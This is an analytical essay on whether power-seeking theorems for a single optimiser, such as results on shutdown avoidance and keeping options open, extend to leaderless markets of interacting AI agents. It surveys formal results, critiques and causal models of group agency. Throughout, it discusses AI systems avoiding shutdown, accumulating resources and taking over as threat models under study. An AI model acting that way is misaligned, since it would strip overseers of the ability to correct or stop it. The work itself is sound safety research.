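# Do power-seeking theorems for a single optimiser apply to groups of interacting agents?

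## The question and the steps of the argument

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about a single decision-maker that pursues a goal as well as possible. They show that, for most of the goals it might be given, the best plan keeps many options open and avoids shutdown. The theorems formalise an older, looser idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. This matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it suggests that a system could resist its operators even though nobody designed it to.

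All of this concerns one decision-maker. It is an open question whether the same conclusion holds for a group of interacting agents in which no member decides for the rest.

In a hypothetical market, software agents buy and sell work. One agent sells searches of news and company filings, another extracts revenue figures from documents, another runs code on the figures, and a fourth buys from all of them and sells finished financial reports. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar team in which one agent hands out the tasks, and adds that agents might also buy the skills they lack from each other, with no central orchestrator. In a market with no orchestrator and a few hundred times as many agents, customers go elsewhere when a supplier fails, and more agents enter when demand for reports rises. From outside, the market looks like a single effort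 to produce financial reports.

Suppose the company that hosts the market wants to turn it off. Should the company expect the market as a whole to act to stay on? We can use the theorems to answer this for a single optimiser, but the market contains many agents and is not obviously an agent itself.

Leaderless groups that look purposeful are fairly common outside computing. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the examples of an improvising jazz ensemble and a school of fish avoiding a predator. It also includes groups whose members do not share an objective, such as buyers and sellers in a market, or pollinating insects and flowering plants.

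### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. The usual model of its problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the likelihood of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. For the market, a state would record which servers are running and who holds which data. One state would be "off", and every action there would lead straight back to it.

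A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its score is the sum of the rewards it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less: R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. If chance plays a part, the score is the average of this sum over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher.

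A centralised optimiser is a single decision-maker that picks the available course of action that scores highest on one objective. A collective is a set of agents that each choose their own actions and jointly produce outcomes. Ten agents with four actions each have 4¹⁰ joint actions, a little over a million. A centralised optimiser would in effect compare all of them, while each member of the collective compares only its own four actions.

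The difference between a single optimiser and a group of agents matters even when all the agents have the same reward. Suppose two agents each receive 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and 0 if they split up. A centralised optimiser sends both left. Two separate agents that are both going right may keep doing so indefinitely, because if either switches alone, the shared reward drops from 1 to 0.

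Applying the theorems to each member in turn does not avoid the problem. This approach treats the other agents as part of the environment and includes their behaviour in the transition probabilities, which is valid only if their policies stay fixed. Agents that learn from one another change their policies. The conclusion would also be about each member rather than the group. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) conjecture that policies that are optimal when the distant future is given enough weight tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents. If every agent in the market did that, they might fight over the servers instead of acting together to protect them.

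### The transfer argument

To reach the group itself, one needs a longer argument:

1. A centralised optimiser has the power-seeking tendency: for most goals, it chooses in ways that keep its options open.
2. The collective's behaviour approximates that of a centralised optimiser.
3. The tendency survives that degree of approximation.
4. So the collective has the power-seeking tendency.

Proofs support step 1, but they establish something narrower than its wording suggests. Turner and colleagues' results cover optimal policies in finite MDPs. They reasonably expect the main conclusions to generalise, but have not proved it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the power-seeking theorems fail to establish instrumental convergence in a form strong enough to support the fear that artificial agents will disempower humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue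 power by default?* (2025) is more favourable to the idea, but one of its results is that no notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face. When two options are unranked, knowing that the agent seeks power doesn't help predict which it will choose. The paper argues that convergence results become more predictive if future agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

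Neither criticism refutes the mathematics, but both limit what the argument can show about groups, because a group cannot inherit a stronger tendency to seek power than the single optimiser had.

Step 2 looks like the weakest. The members may want different things that do not combine into a single objective. Even if they want the same thing, they may lack the information to pursue it together, or get stuck as the two agents above did. A subtler mistake is to read step 2 so loosely that it is always true.

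A toy example shows how a group can behave differently from its members. A committee of three agents chooses among four outcomes: the system switches off, or it stays on and does A, B or C. Each agent independently ranks the outcomes at random and names its favourite. If all three name the same outcome, that outcome happens. Otherwise the system switches off as a precaution. A single optimiser with a random ranking, or any committee member deciding alone, would keep the system on three times in four, because three of the four outcomes involve staying on. The committee keeps it on only if all three agents name A, all name B or all name C, which has a probability of 3 × (1/4)³ = 3/64, a little under 5%.

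Yet whatever the committee does, its choice maximises some objective. If the system goes off, for example, the choice maximises an objective that scores "off" highest. So if step 2 means only that the collective's choice matches the choice of *some* optimiser, the committee always satisfies it. Step 1 is true as well, and the conclusion is badly wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) run into a similar difficulty. Under their basic definition, anything counts as an agent with a constant utility function, and describing it that way yields no false predictions but no interesting ones either.

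The committee doesn't respond to a change of preferences as an optimiser would. Suppose its members disagree and the system goes off. If we then swap "off" and "A" in every member's ranking, the members still disagree, so the system still goes off. An optimiser that had chosen "off" would switch to A after the same swap. Step 2 therefore has to cover how the group's choice changes when its members' preferences change, as well as what the group chooses under a given set of preferences.

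Step 3 can fail even when the match is close. Suppose the market agrees with an optimiser on 99 decisions out of 100, and the hundredth is whether to let the company switch it off. We can't infer anything about power-seeking from this agreement, because the one disagreement is on the decision where the tendency would have shown up. However, the tendency may not require near-optimal behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) derives it from a different property, which is that swapping which outcomes get which utilities also swaps the decision. Many utility-based ways of deciding have this property, so a collective that is far from optimal might keep the tendency if its departures from optimality preserve the property.

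Step 4 should follow from the other three, but only if "most goals" means the same thing throughout the argument. For a centralised optimiser, one counts rearrangements of a single reward function. A collective has a list of utility functions, one per member, so one must decide which rearrangements of the list to count. One could rearrange every member's utilities in the same way or let each member's vary independently, and the two methods can give different answers. In the committee example, if the three members start with identical rankings and one rearranges all three together, the system stays on in three-quarters of the cases, as with a single optimiser. The figure of 5% comes from letting the rankings vary independently.

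If the transfer argument fails for some group, that group may still tend to seek power for another reason. A direct proof about groups could establish this tendency without the transfer argument.

### Why the question comes up

Most safety methods for AI assume one powerful system that its developer can test and correct. Tomašev and colleagues (2025) think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, may instead first arrive as a network of agents with complementary skills, none of them generally capable. They call this the "patchwork" hypothesis and argue for it mainly on economic grounds. A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so they expect businesses to buy cheaper specialist agents, which will find each other and trade through standard communication protocols. They warn that nobody may notice straight away when such a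 network becomes generally capable.

They describe two forms the patchwork could take. Agents might form group agents, as people form corporations, which can have goals distinct from those of their members. Or they might interact as traders do in a financial market, each following its own incentives while prices combine the results. Only the first is close to asserting step 2. At one point they call AGI on this view a "state of affairs" rather than an entity, and it is hard to see why a state of affairs should maximise anything.

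Some features of AI agents make them more likely than people to be united. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents may be copies of one model, which should reduce conflict within the group, and that they can exchange information very quickly. But the patchwork AGI hypothesis is mainly about capability. Tomašev and colleagues propose to recognise a patchwork AGI by testing whether a network routinely solves problems, across enough fields, that no member could solve alone. A network could pass that test even if its members had no common goal.

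The distinction between capability and unified agency predates the patchwork hypothesis. In 2019 K. Eric Drexler set out a model called Comprehensive AI Services. Tomašev and colleagues summarise it as the view that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating modular services, each limited to its task, than from one monolithic agent. If that is right, a system could do everything a unified superintelligence could do without being a unified agent, and anyone who relies on step 2 has to argue for it case by case.

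Some researchers go further and treat having many agents as a safety feature. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building systems from agents with deliberately limited information, tools and budgets. They argue that narrow agents' goals are easier to check and that people can monitor the messages between agents. Designers can also steer the overall result with voting rules and market mechanisms, which have no equivalent in a monolithic system. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that regulating visible transactions between agents may be easier than aligning a single opaque system.

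The transfer argument would be a problem for this kind of steering, which works by changing what the members have reason to do. If the group really does behave like an optimiser, this changes the group's objective. But the tendency to seek power is supposed to hold across *most* objectives, so a regulator who adjusts the incentives could move the group from one power-seeking objective to another, unless she knows which objectives are the exceptions. Hyland and colleagues recognise some of this danger. They concede that an orchestrator with unrestricted access could become the new monolith, and in an appendix they allow that large populations of agents may develop instrumental convergence at the level of the system. For the latter claim, they cite the older literature on AI drives and offer no derivation.

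*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) does not contain the derivation, although it builds directly on the patchwork hypothesis and discusses both instrumental convergence and groups. It takes instrumental convergence from earlier work, as a claim about individual systems. It separately claims that agents that each look aligned in isolation can drift into collusion as they interact, because each has latent goals that testing missed. It also says that coalitions may form new goals of their own, but it does not argue, or strictly speaking assume, that such goals would bring a drive for power.

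Its formal model is awkward for the transfer argument anyway. Pierucci and colleagues expect the worst problems to come from games in which the agents settle on an outcome with lower total welfare than they could have had. Such a group is not maximising its members' total payoff, which is the most natural candidate for the single objective in step 2. Their remedy, however, is to impose sanctions larger than anything an agent could gain by departing from the best joint outcome, so that staying there becomes an equilibrium. If the agents do settle there, and the rules are updated as payoffs change, the group in this model will act much like a centralised optimiser of total welfare, which would make step 2 more nearly true.

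Jørgensen and colleagues come closest to supplying part of the argument. They give a formal account of when one can model a group as a single agent, which is the subject of step 2, but their main text has no theorem about power-seeking. Three searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no paper that proves the whole argument from step 1 to step 4. The searches did not cover the wider web or the online forums where much of this work first appears, so an informal proof could exist there.

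## The power-seeking theorems and what they assume

Step 1 of the transfer argument, the claim about a single optimiser, rests mainly on two papers. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the original theorems, and Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended them beyond optimal policies in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. The later result is more useful here because groups rarely act optimally.

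### How to measure power

Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward function, so it describes what can happen but not the agent's goal. They then ask which actions an optimal policy would take under each of many reward functions.

Their measure of power, which they write in capitals as POWER, is an average over those reward functions. Let V*(s) be the best score an agent can get from state s under a reward function R. Then

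POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1. POWER is the reward per step that we would expect an optimal agent to receive from here on if we did not yet know its reward function.

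Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays off and collects that state's reward, so the POWER of "off" is 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to a neighbouring state and stay there gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. If it must come straight back after each visit to the neighbouring state, its POWER is in between, at 7/12 when it values future rewards as much as immediate ones.

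These values depend on the reward functions we average over. If we consider only the reward function that is 1 when the agent is off and 0 otherwise, "off" becomes the most powerful state. So if we claim that staying on gives an agent more power, we have to specify for which goals.

Turner and colleagues call one action power-seeking relative to another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Optimal agents don't always take such actions. In a counterexample from the paper, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the other move is a detour for most reward functions. The claim that optimal policies tend to seek power therefore doesn't follow from the definition. It needs a proof and can fail in some environments.

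### Counting rearranged goals

The proofs work by counting, and a much simplified version of the video game Pac-Man shows how. If Pac-Man goes left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to do this:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
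| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

A player who maximises utility survives under four of the six arrangements. These six arrangements are the orbit of the utility function, and the count of four would be the same for any three different numbers.

In Turner and colleagues' theorems, "most reward functions" means most of each orbit, but "most" does not require a majority. "Most" of an orbit favour an option if at least as many reward functions in it favour that option as favour its rival. The comparison ignores reward functions that are indifferent between the two.

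Their condition for winning the vote is that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. An option here is a record of how often the agent would visit each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. The options on the right contain a copy of those on the left if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every left-hand option into a right-hand one. In Pac-Man, swapping the ghost with the cherry turns the only left-hand option into "end with the cherry", which leaves the apple as an extra option on the right.

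Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour right as favour left. The argument also requires that the agent can enter the two regions only through its choice between left and right.

The exact-copy requirement is strict, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries are hard to satisfy if the theorem has to hold for every discount rate. They are easier to satisfy for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, which corresponds to γ = 1. The states it passes through before settling don't affect that average, so we need only compare the places where it could settle, such as a state it can stay in or a loop it can repeat forever.

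The result about shutdown comes from this case. If there are at least three states in which the agent could remain for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it better to end up somewhere else. A robot can pause in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, but it cannot leave "off", so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid being switched off at all.

The shutdown result is therefore a theorem about very patient agents. POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly gains POWER for a perfectly patient agent also gains it for an almost perfectly patient one. Turner and colleagues left to future work the question of whether the same holds for which actions are optimal. In the market from the previous section, members that plan only as far as their next payment would be much less patient than this.

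### From optimal to retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli noticed that the counting argument hardly depends on optimality. It requires only that swapping utilities changes the decision from the ghost to the fruit.

Let A be the smaller set of outcomes and B the larger one. A decision procedure takes a targeting parameter θ, such as a utility function. f(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A given θ. The procedure favours A at θ if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ).

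In their definition 3.3, a procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that, whenever the procedure favours A at a parameter θ, it favours B at φ·θ, which is θ permuted by φ.

Definition 3.5 asks for several such permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, which may differ from one orbit to another. For every parameter θ in the orbit at which the procedure favours A:

1. each φᵢ·θ makes the procedure favour B;
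2. each φᵢ·θ is a parameter that the procedure could actually receive;
3. no two of the permutations ever produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 then states that, in every orbit, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof is short:

1. Collect all the parameters in the orbit that favour A. Call their number a.
2. Apply φ₁ to each of them. By conditions 1 and 2, the results are all permitted parameters that favour B. There are a of them, because a permutation never sends two different parameters to the same place.
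3. Do the same with φ₂ and the rest. This gives n batches of a parameters each, all of which favour B.
4. By condition 3 no parameter is in two batches, so at least n × a parameters favour B.

In Pac-Man, two arrangements favour the ghost. Swapping the ghost with the cherry turns these into two arrangements that favour survival, and swapping the ghost with the apple turns them into the other two. So n is 2, and the ratio of four to two matches the theorem's guarantee.

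The result fails without condition 3. An example in the appendix of Turner and Tadepalli's paper amounts to a rule that picks the ghost when the utilities of ghost, cherry and apple are (10, 5, 0), (5, 0, 10) or (0, 10, 5), and otherwise picks a fruit. Each of the two swaps turns these three arrangements into three that lead to a fruit, but both swaps produce the same three. The rule is therefore retargetable in two ways, yet only three arrangements lead to a fruit, the same number as lead to the ghost.

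The theorem covers other procedures besides maximising utility. One is picking one of the three outcomes at random, which gives survival a probability of 2/3 whatever the utilities are, so no parameter favours the ghost and there is none to flip. A player who minimises utility also survives under four of the six arrangements. A satisficer, who picks at random among all the outcomes worth at least 3, favours survival under two arrangements, gives survival and the ghost equal probability under the other four, and never favours the ghost.

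The parameter need not be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision rule whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, under which the agent goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Permuting the six numbers can change the decision, and five of the six lead to survival.

The theorem does not apply to a rule called "stubborn", which picks the ghost whatever the parameter is, because no permutation changes its decision. The committee in the previous section is stubborn in this sense whenever its members disagree.

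They also prove that the n-to-1 tendency holds for any procedure that chooses from a fixed set of options based only on how much expected utility each option offers. The proof assumes that the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, and that the swaps involved leave the full set of options unchanged. The result covers many kinds of imperfect optimiser, including ones that merely choose better options more often, or that sample a few options and take the best.

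A procedure has the power-seeking tendency if it usually ends up in the larger set of outcomes, for whatever reason. The theorem covers random choice and utility minimisers, so "seek" in the paper's title should not be read as implying a drive. A proof of this tendency for the market would show that it usually stays on, but not that it wants to, or that it would do anything clever if someone tried to stop it.

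### What Montezuma's Revenge adds

The Pac-Man example assumes that the player can reach the fruit. Turner and Tadepalli examine this assumption with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. The game is hard to learn because rewards are rare.

Their example starts with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. If we permute the rewards of these actions, a procedure that picks the action with the highest reward will avoid "down" at least four times as often as it chooses it, since there are four alternatives. But if going down is the only way to stay alive, and we instead permute the rewards of the outcomes the player can reach, most reward functions favour going down. The same framework therefore gives opposite predictions about the same move, depending on whether we permute rewards over actions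 or outcomes, and retargetability over outcomes is the kind that bears on power.

The next question is whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. The player can reach far more game screens by leaving than by staying. A procedure that could find the final screen with the highest reward would therefore leave under the great majority of reward functions. Those reward functions would outnumber the ones under which it stays by roughly the ratio of screens outside the room to screens inside it.

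Real learning algorithms can't do this search. For these, Turner and Tadepalli use a simpler reward, a fixed number of points for each type of item the player holds at the end. There are four types (keys, swords, torches and amulets), so the targeting parameter is a list of four numbers. DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves the first room. The player stays there whatever the four numbers are, so nobody can retarget it to leave.

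A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. In the first room the player can get a key, and in the others it can also get a sword. Suppose all items have different positive values. If the trained player stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the player would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two values would therefore make it leave. This algorithm is retargetable, unlike DQN, only because it can reach more outcomes. They expect Go-Explore, which is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable.

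Parts of this analysis are informal, and the suggestion that more impressive algorithms are generally more retargetable is explicitly speculative. It is plausible, though, and if true it is worrying, because an incompetent system may look safe under every reward function we try and then stop looking safe once it improves, even if its reward function stays the same.

### What a collective would have to satisfy

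Theorem 3.6 is not stated in terms of agents, so the function f could describe a person, a training process or a market, as long as the theorem's conditions hold. Those conditions are demanding for a group in several ways.

The theorems require a single targeting parameter. A group can supply one as a list of all its members' utility functions, but permuting the outcomes in those functions must give another list that the group could have had (condition 2 of definition 3.5). Suppose that every agent in the market cares only about its own bank balance. Now swap two outcomes in everyone's utilities, one in which the search agent is rich and one in which the code-running agent is rich. The search agent now prefers the outcome in which it is poor and the code-running agent is rich. No member of this market could have such a preference, so this swap doesn't meet the condition, and we would have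 to find other swaps that do.

The members also need a common set of outcomes. If one agent's utilities are about web searches and another's are about spreadsheets, they share no outcomes to relabel. We can avoid this problem by describing outcomes as complete states of the shared environment and letting each agent be indifferent to most of the details. However, the more indifferent the agents are, the fewer differences in utility remain to be swapped.

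The theorems also assume competence, which for a group means joint competence. Turner and colleagues construct an environment that shows how an agent may have fewer options in practice than in theory. Half of the actions available at the start lead left and half lead right. The left has two final states, both easy to reach. The right has three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. By the standard definition, there is more POWER on the right. But an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find those two states, so in practice it has more power on the left.

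They therefore define a second version of POWER, which uses the policies the agent would come up with instead of optimal ones. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and full weight on long-run reward, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the starting state. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easily reached final states, and to 5/6 with complete knowledge.

Even a group of very capable agents can be in the same position as the agent that acts at random. Suppose the market could stay on if forty particular agents copied their data to another host in the same minute. A centralised optimiser would find that plan, but the agents may never find it, in which case staying on is not an outcome they can reach once the company decides to shut the market down. The theorems assume that avoiding shutdown is possible and can't be used to establish whether it is.

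The 2021 results hold only in finite MDPs and assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, whereas members of a group usually see only part of what is going on. Theorem 3.6 doesn't assume a finite environment, but Turner and Tadepalli say they do not see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. They conjecture, but have not proved, that a procedure will tend to seek power after finite time if it converges on another procedure that has this tendency.

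### Are these the goals that systems will have?

The most natural objection to these theorems is that nobody chooses a reward function by randomly rearranging values. Thorstad gives the example of an agent whose values favour shutting down. Under most rearrangements of those values, it would prefer to stay on. But the agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under a rearrangement tells us little about what it will do.

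Turner and colleagues' count gives each member of an orbit equal weight, but they concede in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to be specified in practice, because designers try to choose good reward functions. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but this is a claim about engineering that the theorems don't establish.

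When the larger set is vastly larger, the conclusion holds even if the choice of goals is quite biased. If a procedure has the n-to-1 tendency, at most 1/(n + 1) of each orbit favours the smaller set. If no arrangement is more than c times as likely as it would be under equal weights, the probability that the system favours the smaller set is at most c/(n + 1). With n = 999 and c = 10, this is 1%. In Pac-Man, where n is 2, the bound reaches 1 when c is 3, which makes it useless.

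The bound is uninformative when selection is deliberate. A designer who reliably trains agents to accept shutdown is choosing from the small part of the orbit, and c may then be very large. How far the theorems apply to real systems therefore depends on how precisely training controls their goals. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained agent need not be trying to maximise the reward used to train it.

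Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took up this problem in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent has learnt one of the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. They then prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down. Intuitively, training doesn't determine the value of states the agent never encountered, so one can rearrange those values without contradicting the training data.

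This is an improvement because the goals it counts are ones that training could have produced, but it still needs an assumption about which of those goals training is likely to select. The agent may let people switch it off in a new situation if training favours simple goals, or if it has learnt in other situations that it should. Applying the theorem to a group is harder still, because training may have shaped each member separately, while the theorem concerns the goal of whatever makes the decision.

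Thorstad has another argument against counting that is harder to dismiss. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only something harmless there, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. If we accept this, we have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. If we don't, presumably because any sensible agent would regard one sheep-counting state as much like another, then we no longer trust counting reward functions as a guide to what agents will do.

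Definition 3.5 offers a partial answer. Its second condition allows us to restrict the parameters to goals a system might really have. If none of these goals distinguishes between states in Dreamland, we cannot permute the rewards within it, and the whole network counts as a single outcome. Similarly, if the reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* depends only on the items held, thousands of different screens have the same reward. But we then need to know which differences matter to the system's goals before we can count outcomes, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge.

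The same goes for the market. It has a huge number of "on" states, which differ in who holds which file and which server is busy. If the agents care about little more than who gets paid, we can't infer an equally strong tendency to stay on from that number.

### How much power, and for what?

Even if the theorems assume the right goals, a tendency to keep options open falls far short of catastrophe. Thorstad distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would be useful to him, he says, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. To support the fear of disempowerment, the theorems would have to show that an agent would pursue power to the point where its success would permanently end humanity's control, and they do not show this.

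He also argues that shutdown avoidance helps to explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why an agent would try. That seems slightly unfair to the theorems, which also cover agents with harmless goals. An agent whose only goal is to count paper clips could resist being switched off without trying to disempower anyone. Still, Thorstad is right that the step from resisting shutdown to taking control of the world needs its own argument. For that step, Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about accumulating resources.

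In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) goes further than his theorems and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. This forecast may be right, but it relies on assumptions about what such an AI could do that are not in the proofs. The transfer argument needs only the weaker claim that a group tends to stay on and keep its options open.

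Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* helps show how strong that modest version is. Tarsney drops the MDP and its sums of rewards, and considers an agent that makes a series of choices leading to final outcomes. From any point in the series, the agent has a set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He also makes the assumption about goals explicit. The agent's utility function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives zero probability to total indifference. This distribution represents the beliefs of an observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants.

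If one choice makes available every lottery that another does, and others too, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If that choice would let the agent do at least slightly better whatever it wanted, the agent will almost certainly take it. But when the larger set of lotteries contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in Turner and colleagues' condition, Tarsney can guarantee only that the agent is *at least as* likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

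He gives an example with three outcomes. Going up yields them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives the agent strictly more options. But only agents that would have gone down anyway would choose the additional option. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, and these preferences are equally likely.

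This is one reason the ranking mentioned in the previous section is incomplete. Most real choices close off some possibilities and open up others, as when the market chooses between buying more servers and hiring better search agents. A large group could conceivably come within reach of the near-absolute power that would make the ranking more informative before any of its members did.

The choice between staying on and being switched off is more promising. Tarsney points out that an agent that survives can usually, by doing nothing, get the same result as if it had been destroyed. Surviving then leaves open every outcome that being destroyed does, and normally more, without any relabelling. A centralised optimiser could produce the same result as switching the market off by telling every agent to stop. If the agents choose for themselves, there may be no one who can make them all stop at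 once, and the market then couldn't produce that result while staying on.

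## What it means for a group to behave like one agent

Step 2 of the transfer argument is the claim that a collective behaves approximately like a centralised optimiser. We can't test this by recording what the group does and looking for an objective that its actions maximise, because one can be found for every group.

### Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Suppose the company that hosts the market has a complete log of the states the market passed through last month. We can define a reward function that is 1 in each of those states and 0 in all others. Under this function, the market collected the maximum reward at every step, so no other course of action could have scored higher. But we could build such a function from any log, including that of a market that collapsed in the first week, so being able to build one gives us no reason to expect any particular behaviour next month.

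A constant reward function also fits everything. This is a familiar nuisance in inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Let V be the list of scores that a policy π earns from each state. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving between states under π, and P_a the same probabilities when the agent takes action a. Then π is optimal exactly when

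(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0 for every action a.

This means that taking action a once and then returning to π would not leave the agent better off on average in any state. If the reward is constant, V is the same in every state, so the left-hand side is zero whatever the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take this theorem from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell and add that a constant reward still fits after any number of experiments.

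We can exclude indifference by assumption. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) considers agents that give every optimal action some chance of being chosen. If such an agent were indifferent between its actions, it would sometimes take each of them, so any action it never takes must be worse than those it does take. This is a strong assumption to make about a market, which may never do something only because none of its agents has thought of it.

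More varied evidence removes most of the other ambiguity. Amin and Singh let an experimenter change the environment while the agent's reward function stays fixed. If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, a few environments are enough to recover any reward function that isn't constant, apart from its zero point and unit. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for an agent observed under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, or under two discount rates.

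Both results assume that the agent is optimal, but a group may not be. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how the agent plans. The two agents described earlier both go right for a reward of 1, although both going left would give them 2. An observer who assumed that the pair was optimal would conclude that it prefers going right.

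### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper contrasts a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would charge a different price if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

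Whether something is an agent then depends on where we draw its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues treat most reinforcement learning agents in the same way. The policy stops changing when training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

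A market can adapt even if none of its members can. Suppose every agent in it has a fixed policy, but customers drop the ones that fail. The mix of agents then changes with demand. So the company has to decide whether entry and exit are part of its market before it can ask whether the market is an agent.

However, Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorems compare a procedure's choices across permutations of its targeting parameter in the same environment, so a group can adapt to a changed environment without meeting their conditions. Suppose a market is built to shut itself down at midnight and always does so, however the company rearranges the servers and whatever the members want. One reward function predicts everything it does. But permuting the members' utilities never changes its aim, so the theorems do not apply to it, and it does not tend to stay on. Behavioural equivalence therefore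 has to hold when the goals change as well as when the environment does.

### Causal games and their summaries

Jørgensen and colleagues have given the fullest formal account found so far of when a group counts as a single agent. They build on causal games, which are diagrams of strategic situations with arrows from causes to effects. The diagram's object variables are decisions, chance events and payoffs, and each takes a value every time the game is played. Each object variable also has a mechanism variable, which determines how that object variable depends on its causes. For a decision, the mechanism variable is the agent's policy.

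Mechanism variables distinguish changes that agents can adapt to from changes that they can't. If the company shuts the agents down without warning, their policies stay the same, but if it announces the shutdown in advance, they may choose different ones. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) represents an announced change as an intervention on mechanism variables, so that its effects pass through the agents' choice of policy.

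Jørgensen and colleagues then compare two models of the same system. The low-level model contains every agent, while in the high-level model a single agent replaces the group. Two kinds of mapping connect them:

- A value mapping, τ, turns low-level values into high-level ones. For the market, it might add up the reports that all the agents deliver.
- An intervention mapping, ω, turns changes to the low-level mechanisms into changes to the high-level ones. It might translate "these forty customers now want twice as many reports" into "demand has risen by 10%".

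There are now two ways to predict the effect of a change in demand. We can make the change in the low-level model, let all the agents settle into new policies, and add up the reports. Or we can translate the change first and let the single high-level agent respond to it. The high-level model is a valid summary, which they call a mechanised abstraction, if both routes give the same probabilities. In symbols, for every low-level intervention y that ω covers,

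P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y)),

where V stands for the low-level object variables, V* for the high-level ones, and P and P* for the probabilities in the two models. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes at all.

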